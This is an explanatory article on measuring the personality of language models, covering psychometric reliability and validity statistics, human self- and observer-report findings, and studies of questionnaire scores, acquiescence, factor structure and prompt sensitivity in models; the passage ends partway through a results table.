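# Measuring the personality of language models: self-report questionnaires compared with observer ratings and behavior

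## How personality is measured and how a measure is checked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People often describe chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, the way they would describe an acquaintance, for example as warm, or as a bit stiff and too quick to agree. Researchers in computer science and psychology have tried to turn these impressions into measurements. The simplest method is to give the model a personality questionnaire meant for people and read its answers as a description of how it tends to act. Some researchers distrust those answers, so they have people or other models rate what the model says in conversation, or they give it tasks and count its choices.

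Self-reports, observer ratings and behavior can disagree, and then someone has to decide which to believe. Huang and Hadfi (2025) point out in *Beyond Self-Reports* that role-playing models are already used in mental health support and education. A tutor that describes itself as patient but isn't would be a practical problem. Psychologists have argued for about a century over which of these methods to use with people, and most of the tools for checking a measure come from that argument.

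### From answers to a trait score

In personality psychology, a trait is a lasting tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way, which people have to different degrees. The most common scheme has five broad traits, the Big Five: openness (imagination, curiosity, a taste for art and ideas), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Many authors reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, note that the same five traits have emerged across inventories, ages, languages and cultures, though some psychologists prefer other schemes.

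A questionnaire consists of items, which are short statements such as "Am the life of the party". The respondent rates each one on a graded scale, called a Likert scale. Huang and Hadfi used 50 statements from the International Personality Item Pool, a free public collection, with answers from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Each statement belongs to one trait, and a trait's score is the mean of the answers to its statements.

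Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. For example, agreeing with the extraversion item "Don't talk a lot" indicates lower extraversion. The scorer flips the answers to these items before taking the mean, so on a scale from 1 to 5, an answer of *x* becomes 6 − *x*. The example below shows the arithmetic with four items instead of the usual ten.

| Extraversion item | Answer | Direction | Scored as |
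|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | 4 | normal | 4 |
| Start conversations | 4 | normal | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | 2 | reversed | 4 |
| Keep in the background | 1 | reversed | 5 |

The trait score is (4 + 4 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 4.25.

Reverse-keyed items guard against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Someone who answers 5 to all four items above gets 5, 5, 1 and 1 after the reversed items are flipped, for a mean of 3. Without reversed items, the same person would score 5, the most extraverted score possible. This protection is partial, because a moderately extraverted person who answers 3 throughout also gets a 3, and researchers can tell the two apart only by looking at the raw answers. Reversed items don't protect against social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good, because a respondent who wants to look outgoing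 can see which way to answer both kinds of item.

### Three places to look for a trait

The first method is self-report, and most research on people uses only this method. It costs little, and respondents have been present for all of their own behavior. The second is observer report, which psychologists usually call informant report. A spouse, friend, colleague or stranger answers much the same items about the person under study, called the target.

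The third is recorded behavior. The psychologist Simine Vazire wanted a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a person's character, so she had 165 volunteers complete several tasks. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), they took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion so that she could see who took charge, and gave a filmed two-minute speech to stern-faced experimenters on what they liked and disliked about their own bodies. Larger studies use school grades and job performance for the same purpose. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a language model's choices, recommendations and completed tasks in a concrete situation as behavior.

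Behavior also has to be interpreted, even though it seems the obvious standard for checking the other measures. Someone must decide, for example, whether taking charge of a discussion shows extraversion or impatience. A single act is also weak evidence of someone's personality, about as weak as a single questionnaire item. Questionnaires, observer ratings and measures of behavior therefore all need to be checked for what psychologists call reliability, which is whether a measure gives consistent results, and validity, which is whether it measures what its users say it does.

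### Reliability

Nearly every figure in this field is a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement in ranking and spacing). Small correlations are more informative than they look. W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* illustrates this with an *r* of .30 between self-judgments and others' judgments. At that level, of 100 people who call themselves high on a trait, others would place 65 in the high half, compared with 50 by chance.

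Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two rounds of the same measure on the same subjects. In the studies that Connelly and Ones collected, it was roughly .81 to .85 for observers who rated the same person twice within a year.

Cronbach's alpha, which needs only one round, indexes how consistently respondents answer the items of one scale together. For *k* items it is

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

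When items rise and fall together, the sum of their variances is a smaller fraction of the total score's variance, so alpha is higher. Ten items with equal variances and an average correlation of .30 give an alpha of .81. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items are only weakly correlated.

When several raters rate the same targets, the usual index is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the targets rather than from differences between the raters or from noise. Published ICCs come in different versions, which can give different values for the same ratings. Suppose one rater gives three people a 2, a 3 and a 4, and another gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5. An ICC for consistency is 1 because both raters rank and space the three people identically. An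 ICC for absolute agreement treats the constant one-point gap as error, so it is .67.

An ICC can also describe one typical rater or the mean of the whole panel, and here the difference is large. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the mean of *k* raters has the reliability

*r*ₖ = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

If a single rater's reliability is .40, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of (5 × .40) / (1 + 4 × .40) = .77 for the mean of five raters and (7 × .40) / (1 + 6 × .40) = .82 for the mean of seven. Reliability rises because errors specific to each rater cancel out in the mean, though each added rater raises it by less than the one before. Averaging does not remove errors that all the raters share, which is a serious concern when the raters are copies of one model.

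The formula applies to halves of a test as it does to raters. Liu and colleagues split their behavioral scenarios into two random halves and correlated the resulting profiles. The mean correlation was .933. Because each half is half as long as the full set, they applied the formula with *k* = 2 and got .963 for the full set.

### Validity

A measure can pass all of these tests and still measure the wrong thing. For example, four colleagues might fill in an agreeableness scale in January and score 4.8, 4.5, 4.2 and 3.9, then score 4.7, 4.5, 4.3 and 3.9 in June. The test-retest correlation is .98, which is very high. Each of them also gets 20 requests for help with a tedious chore, and they say yes to 11, 14, 14 and 11 of them, respectively. The correlation between the January scores and the number of times they help is zero. The scale measures something stable, perhaps how much each of them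 likes to look kind on paper, but it is unrelated to how often they help.

The same can happen with observers. Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) separate the substance of a personality rating from its evaluation, which is how favorably it portrays the target. In their algebraic model, raters can agree closely and a scale can be highly consistent even when the items reflect no actual characteristic of the target.

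Validity therefore needs evidence from outside the measure. Psychologists look for convergent validity, which means that two different measures of the same trait correlate, such as people's own extraversion scores and their friends' ratings of their extraversion. They also look for discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits do not correlate much. If self-reported extraversion correlated at .60 with friends' ratings of extraversion and at .58 with their ratings of agreeableness, the first figure would be poor evidence about extraversion, because a general good impression would explain both correlations. Criterion validity is the measure's correlation with an outside standard, or criterion, such as grades or counted acts. The criterion has to be relevant to the trait, and a low correlation with an irrelevant one is not evidence against the measure.

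Unreliable measures hide real relations, and psychologists correct for that. The correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Suppose a self-report with a reliability of .80 correlates at .30 with the rating of a single observer, whose reliability is .40. The product of the reliabilities is .32, its square root is .57, and dividing .30 by .57 gives a corrected correlation of .53. Even if the two measures captured precisely the same thing, random error would keep the observed correlation from rising above about .57, so a correlation of .30 is not necessarily a failure. But the corrected value is an estimate of what perfect measures would show, and no real measures are perfect. The correction removes only random error, and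 when the reliabilities are low, it can inflate an imprecise estimate.

### What self-reports and observers get right about people

Connelly and Ones assembled the largest collection of evidence on this, pooling 263 independent samples with some 44,000 target individuals. They tested how well observer ratings agree with those of other observers, agree with the target's self-rating, and predict outcomes. The first two columns of figures below are observed correlations for a single observer. The last two allow for error in the measure of job performance.

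| Trait | Two observers of one person | Self and one observer | Job performance, from one observer | Job performance, from self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .43 | .41 | .11 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness | .36 | .37 | .29 | .20 |
| Emotional stability | .33 | .34 | .17 | .11 |
| Openness | .32 | .34 | .22 | .04 |
| Agreeableness | .32 | .29 | .17 | .11 |

The values in the first column are low. An observer's repeated ratings agree at better than .80, but two observers agree with each other at about half that at best, so most of the disagreement comes from each observer having a settled view. Connelly and Ones conclude that one observer is not enough. Passing .80 takes five raters when single-rater reliability is .45, the best case in their data, and ten when it is a more typical .30.

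The second column is very close to the first. A person agrees with an observer about as well as another observer does, which fits the view that the self is, for many purposes, one more rater. Connelly and Ones cite a study that asked married couples about the items on which they had disagreed. Mostly the two had read the item differently or thought of different occasions, and deliberate faking hardly ever came up. When Connelly and Ones corrected for the noise in observers' ratings, the correlation between self and observers rose to between .71 and .82, depending on the trait, which is a large but incomplete overlap. *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* (Zola, Condon and Revelle, 2021) reports higher raw figures from newer data. For 921 targets whose informants had opted in online, agreement was between .63 and .72 on every trait except openness, where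 it was lower.

Observers agree more with a target's self-ratings when they know the target well, and closeness matters more than hours spent together. Connelly and Ones found that spouses agree best with self-ratings, while colleagues who share an office all week do only somewhat better than strangers. On extraversion, two strangers agree with each other at .40 but with the target at only .22. Some of their agreement presumably comes from shared stereotypes, and some from having watched the same short scene. Agreement was lowest among strangers who knew the target only through text, between .09 and .23 depending on the trait. These last figures are rough, since they rest on three or four samples with about 240 people, but they are relevant here because most observers of a language model see only text.

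Observers do best at prediction. Connelly and Ones report a correlation of .41 between a single observer's ratings of conscientiousness and academic achievement, after correcting for error in the grades. In two earlier reviews, the correlations for self-reports were .25 and .18. Noise in a single observer's ratings still lowers the .41, and the correction for attenuation estimates by how much. The single-rater reliability for conscientiousness is .36, and dividing .41 by its square root, .60, gives .68, close to the .69 that Connelly and Ones report for an unlimited number of observers. The ratings also passed a rough test of discriminant validity, since observers' ratings of agreeableness, which has no obvious bearing on grades, correlated with grades at .01.

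These comparisons call for caution because the observer figures for grades and jobs come from four to nine samples each, and the self-report figures come from other studies with other people. The observers were also mostly classmates, school principals or colleagues who knew the target in the setting where the outcome arose, which would give them an unfair advantage. A follow-up, *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?*, tested this with 291 raters of 97 targets. Personal acquaintances who knew the target only outside work still predicted job performance better than the targets did. This one fairly small sample suggests that the setting doesn't fully explain the observers' advantage. However, self-ratings and observer ratings were equally good at predicting the first impression a person makes on strangers.

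Whether to trust self-reports or observer ratings depends on the trait. David Funder's realistic accuracy model of 1995, on which Connelly and Ones build, breaks an accurate judgment into four steps. The target must do something relevant to the trait, and the observer must be there to see it, notice it, and draw the right conclusion. These steps are easy for visible traits such as extraversion, which shows in talk and gesture, but harder for worry, which can go on all day without anybody noticing. Funder also expected judgments to be less accurate for evaluative traits, where being high or low is clearly desirable, because people hide what is unflattering.

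Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, developed this into the self–other knowledge asymmetry model. It predicts that people are the best judges of their own hard-to-see traits, such as neuroticism, and that others judge them best on evaluative traits, such as intelligence. Her study of 165 volunteers supported these predictions. The volunteers were the better judges of their own anxiety, their friends were the better judges of their intelligence and creativity, and even strangers judged extraversion as well as anyone. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she explains that some people rated themselves too high on evaluative traits and others too low, so the errors were not simply vanity, and self-ratings bore almost no relation to the facts. Close others often rated people *more* favorably than those people rated themselves, but still ranked them in the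 right order.

Whether raters get the level of a trait right is a separate question from whether they rank people correctly. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* (Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly, 2019) compared levels across 152 samples and 33,033 people. Self-ratings and informant ratings differed on average by only .038 of a standard deviation, which is evidence against the common belief that people generally rate themselves more kindly than others do. Strangers were the exception, rating people more harshly than those people rated themselves. But a near-zero difference in means is compatible with any correlation between the two sets of ratings, including none. There is also a technical doubt about comparing the means. *Do self-reports and informant-ratings measure the same personality constructs?* tested 3,253 people and found that 28 of 35 scales did not work alike enough in the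 two sources to meet the recommended standard for comparing means, though most were adequate for comparing rankings.

### A language model as the subject

Much of this carries over to language models, but it is often unclear what the subject is. A researcher can question the default model, with no character assigned, or first give it a persona prompt, which tells it to be a certain character. Huang and Hadfi assigned each character a level on every trait and wrote it into the prompt as adjectives, such as "timid, silent, unsociable" for low extraversion. They then had several model observers rate the characters. The same network produces the text for the default assistant and the shy character, but they are different subjects, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

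With an assigned persona, the researcher can also check the questionnaire scores against a known profile, which no human subject has. But a close match may only show that the model repeated the adjectives in its prompt. It doesn't show whether a character described as timid is also timid in conversation.

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a researcher can give one model the same questionnaire a thousand times and get a thousand slightly different answer sheets. These are repeated measurements of one subject, which makes them more like a very long retest than a survey of a thousand people. Averaging more of them gives a more precise estimate of that model's answers to that prompt, but it doesn't show how the model compares with any other. Alpha, the ICC and all validity correlations require subjects that differ from one another. If the only differences are random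 ones between runs, these statistics measure that random variation instead of differences between subjects.

Comparing many models would help, but few are available, and those from the same company are closely related. If questionnaire scores correlated at .50 with some counted behavior across twelve models, and the models were treated as independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −.10 to .83. That range includes both no relation and a very strong one. Researchers can enlarge the sample by writing hundreds of persona prompts, but then the differences between subjects are mostly ones the researchers created, and a high alpha may mean that the model understood the adjectives in the prompts.

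The tests may also be in the training data. The statements of the International Personality Item Pool are on the open web with their scoring key. Huang and Hadfi think it likely that the training data included discussions of personality tests, and they say the effect on the scores is unclear. The effect could be considerable, because a model that has learned which statements belong together could answer them in a consistent direction, reversed items included, and so produce excellent reliability even if its behavior shows no matching tendency. This is less of a problem with human respondents, who can also guess what a questionnaire measures but have rarely read its scoring key.

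The human findings support self-report most strongly for things that only the person can observe, mainly their own feelings. Nobody has shown that a language model has comparable private knowledge when it rates its own anxiety. It would be rash to assume that it does, or that observers judge a model as accurately as spouses and friends judge a person. A rater who reads a handful of transcripts has about as much information as a stranger, and in studies of people, strangers were the weakest judges of nearly everything except extraversion.

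## Questionnaires validated on language models, and the mismatch with human data

Reliability and validity statistics need subjects whose answers differ, but a model that answers a questionnaire as itself tends to give the same answers every time. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues got around this by having each model answer in the role of many different people. The paper is the strongest case for giving human questionnaires to language models, and most of the criticism in this area responds to it or to similar work.

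### One model, 1,250 respondents

Each prompt told the model to match a short biography, such as "I like to garden. I like photography. I love traveling." The researchers combined each of 50 biographies from an existing collection of dialogues with five ways of introducing an item (for example, "Thinking about the statement") and five wordings of the answer scale. This produced 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 versions of the prompt, each counted as one simulated respondent. The same 1,250 respondents filled in every questionnaire, so the researchers could correlate scores across questionnaires.

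The main questionnaire was the IPIP-NEO, which has 300 items, 60 for each Big Five trait. The second was the Big Five Inventory (BFI), with 44 items built around the adjectives people use to describe each other. Eleven more scales covered traits that correlate with the Big Five in people, such as aggression and creativity. Each model gave 523,750 answers. The researchers put each item in a separate prompt that didn't include the model's earlier answers. For Google's PaLM models, they took the most probable of the answer options. For the others, they used software that restricts the output to those options.

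They tested 18 models from Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Others were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions.

### Reliability and validity by model

The table gives results for seven of the 18 models. The alpha column gives the range across the five IPIP-NEO traits. The last two columns give average correlations between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, for matching traits (extraversion with extraversion) and for different traits, ignoring the sign.

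| Model | Training | Alpha | Matching traits | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | −.55 to .67 | .05 | .29 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | tuned | .75 to .93 | .69 | .46 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | tuned | .84 to .96 | .87 | .46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | tuned | .95 to .98 | .90 | .39 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | −.63 to .07 | .00 | .03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | tuned | .81 to .93 | .80 | .39 |
| GPT-4o | tuned | .95 to .97 | .90 | .42 |

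Instruction tuning matters most for getting consistent answers. The base version of Llama 2 70B answered with no consistency, while the tuned version passed. Among tuned models, larger ones generally did better, and the small Mistral 7B Instruct mostly failed, with alphas between .29 and .53.

Alpha can fall below zero when the items of a scale correlate negatively on average. This happens, for example, if some respondents agree with everything and others disagree with everything, because reverse-scoring some items then makes them correlate negatively with the rest. PaLM 62B's conscientiousness answers had an alpha of −.55 but a McDonald's omega (another reliability index) near 1.00, which is a good reason not to rely on any one index.

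The correlations of .90 are strong evidence of convergent validity in the narrow sense that a persona scoring high on extraversion in one questionnaire also scores high in the other. The evidence for discriminant validity is weaker. Serapio-García and colleagues required the correlation between two measures of the same trait to exceed the average correlation between different traits by at least .40. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o met this requirement, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, at .84 against .55, did not. But even the best models had average correlations of around .4 between different traits, whereas the researchers describe the Big Five in people as only weakly correlated. One possible explanation is that the models gave some biographies a generally favorable profile and others a generally unfavorable one.

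To test criterion validity, the researchers checked whether the scores correlated with the other scales as they do in people. Conscientious people, for instance, tend to value achievement, conformity and security. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated with these values at .74, .73 and .59. Tuned models generally came much closer to the human pattern than base models, while size had a less consistent effect.

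However, the criteria here were also questionnaires, filled in by the same model under the same prompts. Anything in the prompt that shifts both sets of answers will create a correlation between them. The questionnaires also used parallel wordings of the answer scale, so a wording that led a model to pick higher numbers on one could do the same on the others. The 1,250 respondents were 50 characters, each described in 25 slightly different wordings, so they varied far less than the sample size suggests. The researchers recognized the general problem of using the same method for both measures, which psychologists call common method bias, and went on to test the models on a writing task.

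### Setting a trait by prompt

To vary the strength of each trait, they first took adjectives known to mark the Big Five in human ratings and added some to fill gaps, for a total of 104. Varying the strength of each adjective gave nine levels per trait. At level 1 of extraversion the persona was "extremely introverted" and "extremely silent", at the middle level it was neither introverted nor extraverted, and at level 9 it was "extremely extraverted" and "extremely talkative". Combining five traits at nine levels with the 50 biographies made 2,250 prompts.

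In 11 of the 12 models tested, the trait level assigned in the prompt correlated with the IPIP-NEO score at an average of .80 or higher. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, almost the whole scale. Mistral 7B Instruct's rose only from 2.32 to 3.10. Traits that the prompt didn't target stayed fairly stable, though conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted more than the rest.

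Setting all five traits at once was harder. The researchers tested all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low levels with the 50 biographies. The average gap between the low and high medians shrank from 3.67 to 2.53 points for Flan-PaLM 540B, and was only 1.33 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. So a model that can play an extreme introvert may still have trouble playing one who is also careless, kind, anxious and curious.

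For the writing task, the researchers gave four of the models the same 2,250 character descriptions and had them write Facebook status updates. They planned 225,000 updates for Flan-PaLM 540B and 1.125 million for each of the others. A research tool called Apply Magic Sauce, which its developers had trained on people's social media posts, then estimated the Big Five from the text, in effect serving as an automated observer. Its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at an average of .67, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people. They also correlated with the trait levels assigned in the prompts, at averages between .68 and .82 depending on the model. The weakest correlation was .47, for Flan-PaLM 540B's openness.

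This is better evidence than another questionnaire would have given, because the assigned trait carried over from questionnaire answers to writing. But the prompt determined both the questionnaire score and the text. For extraversion, Flan-PaLM 540B's questionnaire scores correlated with the assigned level at .97, and its text scores at .76. If the prompt were the only link between the two scores, they would still correlate at about .74 (.97 × .76). The published average of .67 covers more traits, models and prompts, so it isn't directly comparable, but the adjectives in the prompt could produce a correlation of that size on their own.

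The comparison with people is also uneven because the prompts spread the characters from one extreme to the other, whereas most people fall somewhere in the middle. A wider spread raises a correlation even when the underlying relation is the same.

The researchers chose status updates partly because they expected the models to reuse less of the prompt there. The sample posts give little support for this expectation. The adjectives for high agreeableness include "moral" and "honest", and the writer of the sample for that trait calls their mother the most moral person they know and then praises honesty. The sample for low neuroticism is mostly about being 32, living with one's parents and playing video games, which are all details from the biography.

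### Agreeing with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) looked for acquiescence in language models in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They first gave the 50-item Big Five questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat 70B without assigning them personas, and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online.

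When a model agrees with every item, reverse-keyed items move its score toward the midpoint. For example, a model that answers 4 ("agree") to every item of a half-reversed extraversion scale scores exactly 3. This score looks like average extraversion but contains no information about the model's extraversion.

The average doesn't show the problem, so Sühr and colleagues instead subtracted the mean score on the reversed items, after flipping, from the mean score on the normal items. The model that always answers 4 gets 4 − 2 = 2, and one that always answers 5 gets 5 − 1 = 4. A respondent who answers both kinds of item consistently gets about 0, whether introverted or extraverted.

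On the index of how inclined respondents are to agree, people averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each scored 1.5. A score of 1.5 is very unlikely for a human respondent (*p* < .005), but about 11 percent of people score at least as high as GPT-4.

For example, a model with a gap of 1.5 might average 4.25 on the normal extraversion items and 2.75 on the reversed ones, for an overall score of 3.5. It would look clearly extraverted on the normal items alone and slightly introverted on the reversed items alone. Sühr and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the habit may come from training on human feedback, because the people who rate a model's replies may prefer to be agreed with.

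This result is compatible with the high alphas in the earlier study, because a model can agree with too many items and still rank its personas very consistently. Alpha and correlations depend on how scores vary between respondents, so a bias toward agreement that is the same for every persona doesn't affect them.

### What factor analysis checks

Sühr and colleagues also used factor analysis to test whether the models' answers fall into the same five groups as people's answers. Suppose that answers to three items about parties correlate with each other, as do answers to three items about tidiness, but the two sets are unrelated. Factor analysis represents this pattern with two hidden variables, called factors. Each item has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the item follows it. In standardized data with unrelated factors, a loading is the correlation between item and factor.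 If two items load on one factor at .8 and .7, they should correlate at .8 × .7 = .56. The analysis looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations.

An exploratory analysis estimates the loadings without specifying which items belong together. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies the grouping in advance and checks how well it fits the data. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which goes up to 1, with .95 as a conventional minimum. On a well-made Big Five questionnaire, each item should load strongly on its own trait and weakly on the others, and reversed items should load in the opposite direction.

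A high alpha can't replace this check. Suppose a 12-item scale has two groups of six items, which correlate at .60 within a group and at zero between groups. The scale measures two unrelated things, but the average correlation over all pairs is .27 and alpha is .82, which most researchers would accept.

Factor analysis also makes it possible to test measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. If two people are equally extraverted, they should be equally likely to give any particular answer, whichever group they come from. Sühr and colleagues write this as

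F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*),

where *x* stands for the answers, *w* for the level of the trait and *v* for the group. Once the trait level is known, the group should add nothing.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) defines metric invariance, a weaker form of invariance, as requiring only that the loadings match between groups. The groups may still differ in their intercepts, which are the answers expected at a fixed level of the trait. A model that agrees half a point too much with every item, but otherwise answers as people do, would have human loadings and different intercepts. Researchers could compare its personas with each other, but they would have no basis for saying "this model is more extraverted than the average person." If the loadings differ too, it is unclear whether the scores measure the same trait.

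### The structure of the models' answers

For this part, Sühr and colleagues used the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI with 12 items per trait, and 100 personas from the same collection of dialogues that Serapio-García and colleagues used. They presented the items either in separate prompts or in one continuous conversation. In another condition, they used no persona and set the first answer themselves to create some variation in the other 59.

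None of the models produced the five clean groups that appear in human answers. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between normal and reversed items. The table below gives the results with personas, for items asked in one conversation. The CFI columns show how well the answers fit one factor per trait, three narrower factors per trait (sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion), and a five-trait structure across all the items. For people, Sühr and colleagues tested the five-trait structure on answers to the 50-item questionnaire instead of the BFI-2.

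| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three factors per trait | CFI, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .94 | .49 | .61 | .32 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha in the table and the worst fit in two of the three CFI columns. Sühr and colleagues conclude that its alpha can't be read as a sign of reliability, because its responses lack the factor structure that would make alpha meaningful.

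The human data don't reach .95 either, and on the one-factor test GPT-4 does about as well as people. The clearest difference is in the three-factor column, where the fit improves to .90 for people and drops to .55 for GPT-4. But Sühr and colleagues specified the three factors as unrelated to each other, which lowers the fit for a respondent whose sociability, assertiveness and energy rise and fall together. The human .90 comes from the original publication of the BFI-2, so some of the gap might reflect a difference in the analysis. In that publication, adding a factor for acquiescence made the fit for people acceptable or nearly so, but the software couldn't find a solution for that version with the models' answers.

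A hundred personas is also a small sample for 60 items, and a persona of a few short statements, such as "I am a vegan" and "I practice yoga daily", gives a model little information. The exact fit values are therefore uncertain. The failure to form five groups is harder to attribute to small samples, because it appeared in all three models and every version of the prompt.

The same four researchers had already reported in *Do personality tests generalize to large language models?* (2023) that models' answers lack the intended human patterns, so the two papers are not independent confirmation.

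### Repeated answers from a model without a persona

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared language models with people without giving the models personas. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and about 400 times each to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The HEXACO-60 covers six traits, including honesty-humility, and the other questionnaire measures dark traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty. Runs of the same model differed only because of the model's randomness, which the researchers adjusted from run to run.

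GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark traits, the other two models' answers had too little in common to analyze. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory analysis gave an impossible result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with correlations above 1, and no result for GPT-4. An exploratory analysis produced factors, but for both models the main one grouped items by scoring direction rather than content, as it consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items.

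GPT-3.5 Turbo's runs with higher sadistic cruelty scores also had higher honesty-humility scores (*r* = .40), while in people the correlation was −.33. The model's average cruelty score was higher than people's, which would sound like a safety problem if reported alone. In GPT-4, honesty-humility correlated negatively with the dark traits, as it does in people, and a researcher who looked no further might have counted this as evidence of validity.

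The study's weak point is that it treats repeated runs of one model as a population. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong and that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. They argue that the correlations should still have the expected sign even if a model is more like one person, but this doesn't follow, because variation within one subject can have a different pattern from the differences between subjects. Across people, for example, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. The study shows that a model's random variation doesn't resemble human personality differences, but it leaves open whether different models, or different personas, differ in a human-like way.

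### Where the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies tested different subjects. Serapio-García and colleagues always supplied a biography, so their results describe characters that a model plays, while the agreement index and the repeated runs describe the model without a character. GPT-4o could therefore portray 50 people consistently even if its answers about itself were meaningless.

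The real conflict is over personas, which both Serapio-García and Sühr tested. Their alphas are closer than they look. Flan-PaLM 540B's average of about .97 comes from 60 items per trait, which implies an average correlation of about .35 between items. Twelve items with that correlation would have an alpha of .87, the same as people's on the BFI-2 and slightly lower than GPT-4's. The two teams disagree mainly about whether such an alpha is meaningful without the right factor structure.

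Serapio-García and colleagues didn't rely on factor analysis, partly because they weren't designing a new test and partly because their repeated personas didn't vary randomly enough for it. The lack of random variation also counts against their reliability and validity figures, which use the same personas. Their best argument is that trait scores are plain averages, and an average can predict something useful even if its items don't form a neat factor. That is true, but evidence from outside the questionnaire then has to show that the average is useful, and their outside evidence was the writing task with the same adjectives in the prompt.

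They did run an exploratory factor analysis as a supplement, and its results partly support their critics. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72 percent of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the expected trait. For Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45 percent did. Llama 2-Chat 70B had an alpha of .89 for extraversion, but its extraversion scores correlated at only .19 with the factor meant to represent that trait. Sühr and colleagues didn't test the two models that did best here, and they acknowledge that PaLM may be better at simulating people. A confirmatory analysis of those two models, with a few hundred distinct personas, would do much to settle whether their answers fit the expected factor structure.

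A capable model could well reproduce much of the human trait structure when it plays characters, because ordinary language contains that structure. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) examined the internal representations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It derived a representation of each trait separately, from contrasting examples of behavior, and found that these representations related to each other much as the traits do in millions of human ratings. A model can represent how traits go together in people without having those traits.

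Researchers can use a questionnaire if they only need to check an assigned persona. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, uses one only to confirm that its prompts set the intended traits, partly because scores can change with wording and conversation history.

Researchers can study models without personas by comparing many models with each other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this with items written for language models and found five factors, different from the Big Five, that reappeared when the researchers split the data in half. The confirmatory fit was still poor, with a CFI of .65 at best.

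## Whether scores survive rewording, reordering and conversation

Comparing models' personality scores works only if the scores don't depend much on how the questions are phrased. This is a fairly safe assumption for people. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, cite two studies in which people's scores stayed the same when the answer options were reordered. They ran a similar check on language models, and the scores changed a lot.

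### Three prompts for one questionnaire

Gupta and colleagues gave a 300-item IPIP questionnaire to ChatGPT and to the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2. They took three prompts from earlier studies by other groups, so nobody had designed the prompts to trick a model. One prompt listed lettered options after the item, from (A) "Very Accurate" to (E) "Very Inaccurate". Another numbered the options and put them before the item. The third had no list of options and simply asked for a number from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning "agree". Each prompt also had a reversed version, with the options in the opposite order or the meanings of 1 and 5 swapped. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, almost to zero, so chance played little part. These are ChatGPT's scores on two of the traits:

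| Prompt | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Extraversion, reversed prompt | Neuroticism, reversed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.22 | 3.20 | 3.72 | 3.75 |
| Number from 1 to 5 | 2.47 | 2.52 | 3.60 | 3.55 |

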